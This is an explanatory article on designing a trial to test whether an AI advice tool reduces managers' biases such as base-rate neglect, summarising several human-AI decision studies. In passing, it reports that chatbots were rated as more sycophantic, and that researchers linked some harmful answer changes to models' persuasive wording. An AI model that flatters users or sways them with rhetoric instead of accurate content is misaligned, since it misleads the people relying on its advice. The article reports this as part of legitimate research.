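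### Setting up the trial

In one trial, the firm can collect answers from managers alone, from the tool alone, from managers with the tool, and from the same managers later without it, and it needs all four. In round 1, everyone works alone. In round 2, a random half of the managers get the tool. In round 3, everyone works alone again. Each round uses new questions of equal difficulty. Afterwards, the firm gives the tool the round 2 questions in neutral wording and compares its answers with those it gave to the managers' own prompts.

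Invented results might look like this, with each figure showing how far the average estimate was above the correct answer:

| Group | Round 1, alone | Round 2 | Round 3, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the tool | 46 points | 40 points | 38 points |
| Has the tool in round 2 | 46 points | 20 points | 30 points |

The tool reduced the error by 20 points in round 2 (40 − 20) and by 8 points in round 3 (38 − 30), so some of the benefit lasted after the tool was gone. Someone who looked only at the second group would credit the tool with a 26-point reduction in round 2, although six of those points came from practice. A similar practice effect appeared in one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, where people who judged pictures of faces without advice lost most of their initial bias after the first set of pictures.

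To identify which bias caused the errors, the trial needs pairs of questions that differ in one respect, because the size of the errors isn't enough to tell. Some managers should see one version first, and the rest should see the other first.

| Bias | What differs between the two versions | What an unbiased manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | 2% or 10% of all customers cancel | Changes the estimate from 14% to 47% |
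| Sample-size neglect | A 7.5% rate among 40 or 4,000 customers | Is much more confident in the second |
| Framing effect | "2% leave" or "98% stay" | Makes the same decision |
| Anchoring | A high or a low irrelevant number | Gives the same estimate |

For base rates, Jhang used a measure that also works for people. It converts each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and compares how far the estimate moved with how far the base rate moved:

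slope = change in the log-odds of the estimate / change in the log-odds of the base rate

A slope of 1 means the manager gives the base rate its full weight, and a slope of 0 means the manager ignores it. A manager who answers 80% at both base rates has a slope of 0. One who, working alone, answers 60% when the base rate is 2% and 70% when it is 10% has a slope of 0.44 / 1.69, or about 0.26. If that manager's slope rises to 0.6 with the tool, the tool has reduced base-rate neglect. The estimates could still be too high for some other reason, so the firm should also record how far off they are.

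The test should also record confidence, the time taken, the exact prompts and the final decision. Ratings of the tool are a poor substitute for decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. Without the group that got no advice, the researchers could not have told whether both kinds of adviser had the same effect or no effect.

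### Mistakes that spoil the result

A trial in which the advice is always wrong can measure only harm. Suppose a tool raises managers' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the 90% of questions it gets right and lowers it by 30 points on the 10% it gets wrong. Its overall effect is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30, a gain of 15 points. A trial that used only the questions it gets wrong would show a loss of 30 points. The "I don't know" experiments used questions that the model almost always failed, and von Felten and colleagues chose cases so that half the advice was wrong. Such designs are useful for learning how people treat bad advice, but to estimate a tool's effect at work, the firm should sample from the questions its managers actually ask.

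Managers shouldn't learn the correct answers between rounds, since that would help them do better with or without the tool. If they have to answer before seeing the tool's answer, comparing them with a separate group that sees it immediately would show the effect of this cognitive forcing.

A common problem is that a trial has too few people to detect a tool's effect. If 60% of managers neglect the base rate without the tool and 40% do with it, a firm needs about 95 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tool only lowers the figure to 50%, the firm needs about 385 in each group. A firm with 30 managers can ask each of them many questions, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, and the analysis must account for that.

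### When AI analysis helped and when it harmed

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested advice of ordinary quality in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They gave 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience about six sample questions each from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered alone, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

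The researchers counted a change from wrong to right as helpful and a change from right to wrong as harmful.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Helpful changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
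| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, first version | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, second version | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |

Averaged across the models, 17.3% of answers changed for the better and 2.8% for the worse. The larger loss came from good advice that people didn't take, although Cheng and colleagues emphasise the harmful changes, which they link to the models' wording. Participants switched to the correct answer only 36% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and to a wrong answer 10% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. The models were right in 65% of cases, so participants would have done better on average by copying them.

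Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17% of the time even when the model's answer was wrong. The model's analysis may have contained useful facts, or reconsidering the question may have been enough. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the overall gain may not be due to the models.

The evidence that particular biases caused the changes is weaker. Cheng and colleagues classified participants' written reasons and found signs of authority bias, meaning undue deference to an expert source, in 59% of the cases they coded. But participants wrote those reasons after learning the correct answer, which may have influenced what they wrote. It is also hard to call deference a bias when the model is right 85% of the time and the person is right less than 50% of the time. To show that wording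 was responsible, the researchers would have had to give people the same facts in different words. They ran that test only on language models playing the decision-makers.

### Effects that outlast the advice

Glickman and Sharot tested whether people absorb a tool's bias. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

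The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% of them switched towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it called every set sad. The random labels contained no other pattern to learn, so the program could match them best by always giving the more common answer.

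Another 50 people then worked with the biased program. Before using it, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. With the program, they gave their own answer to each set of faces, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer to that set, so they weren't copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such drift.

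Both the program's consistency and its reputation seem to have mattered. The share in the last block reached only 55% both when the researchers told people that the program was another person and when they presented human answers as the program's.

The effect can also be beneficial. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. After each estimate, they decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high shifted people's own estimates upwards by about 2 points. Relative to each person's starting point, the two influences were equally strong, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking managers whether the tool has changed their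 judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias they have learned from it.

Judging faces in half a second is very different from analysing cancellations, and people may resist a tool's influence better when they have time to think. Researchers also took the measurements in the face and dot experiments while people were still using the algorithm. Only a round without the tool, preferably some weeks later, would show whether the effect lasts.

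The firm can avoid part of the loop by training next year's model on which customers actually left, rather than on which ones managers labelled as likely to leave. A model trained on the managers' labels will learn their bias and may exaggerate it. The managers' opinions don't enter the record of who left, but the discounts they offered will have persuaded some customers to stay, so the firm should also include a record of who got a discount.

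### Better than the person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the current generation of tools. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Both figures include a small correction for sample size.

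The average hides two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example had people do several tasks in the same way:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
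| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Giving the AI's advice a fixed weight can't explain the bird result, because no average of 81% and 73% can reach 90%. People must have followed the AI more often on pictures where it was right than where it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The hotel review result fits this explanation, since people working alone did little better than chance, and people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

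An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The results are similar. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, but it suggests having the tool count cancellations while the manager decides which customers to include.

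Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update could be compared with the AI working alone. The others can show whether the tool helped people, but not whether people using it did better than the AI alone. The firm needs that comparison with the AI alone to decide whether it's worth paying a manager to review every flagged customer. Neither analysis measured a particular bias, such as base-rate neglect.
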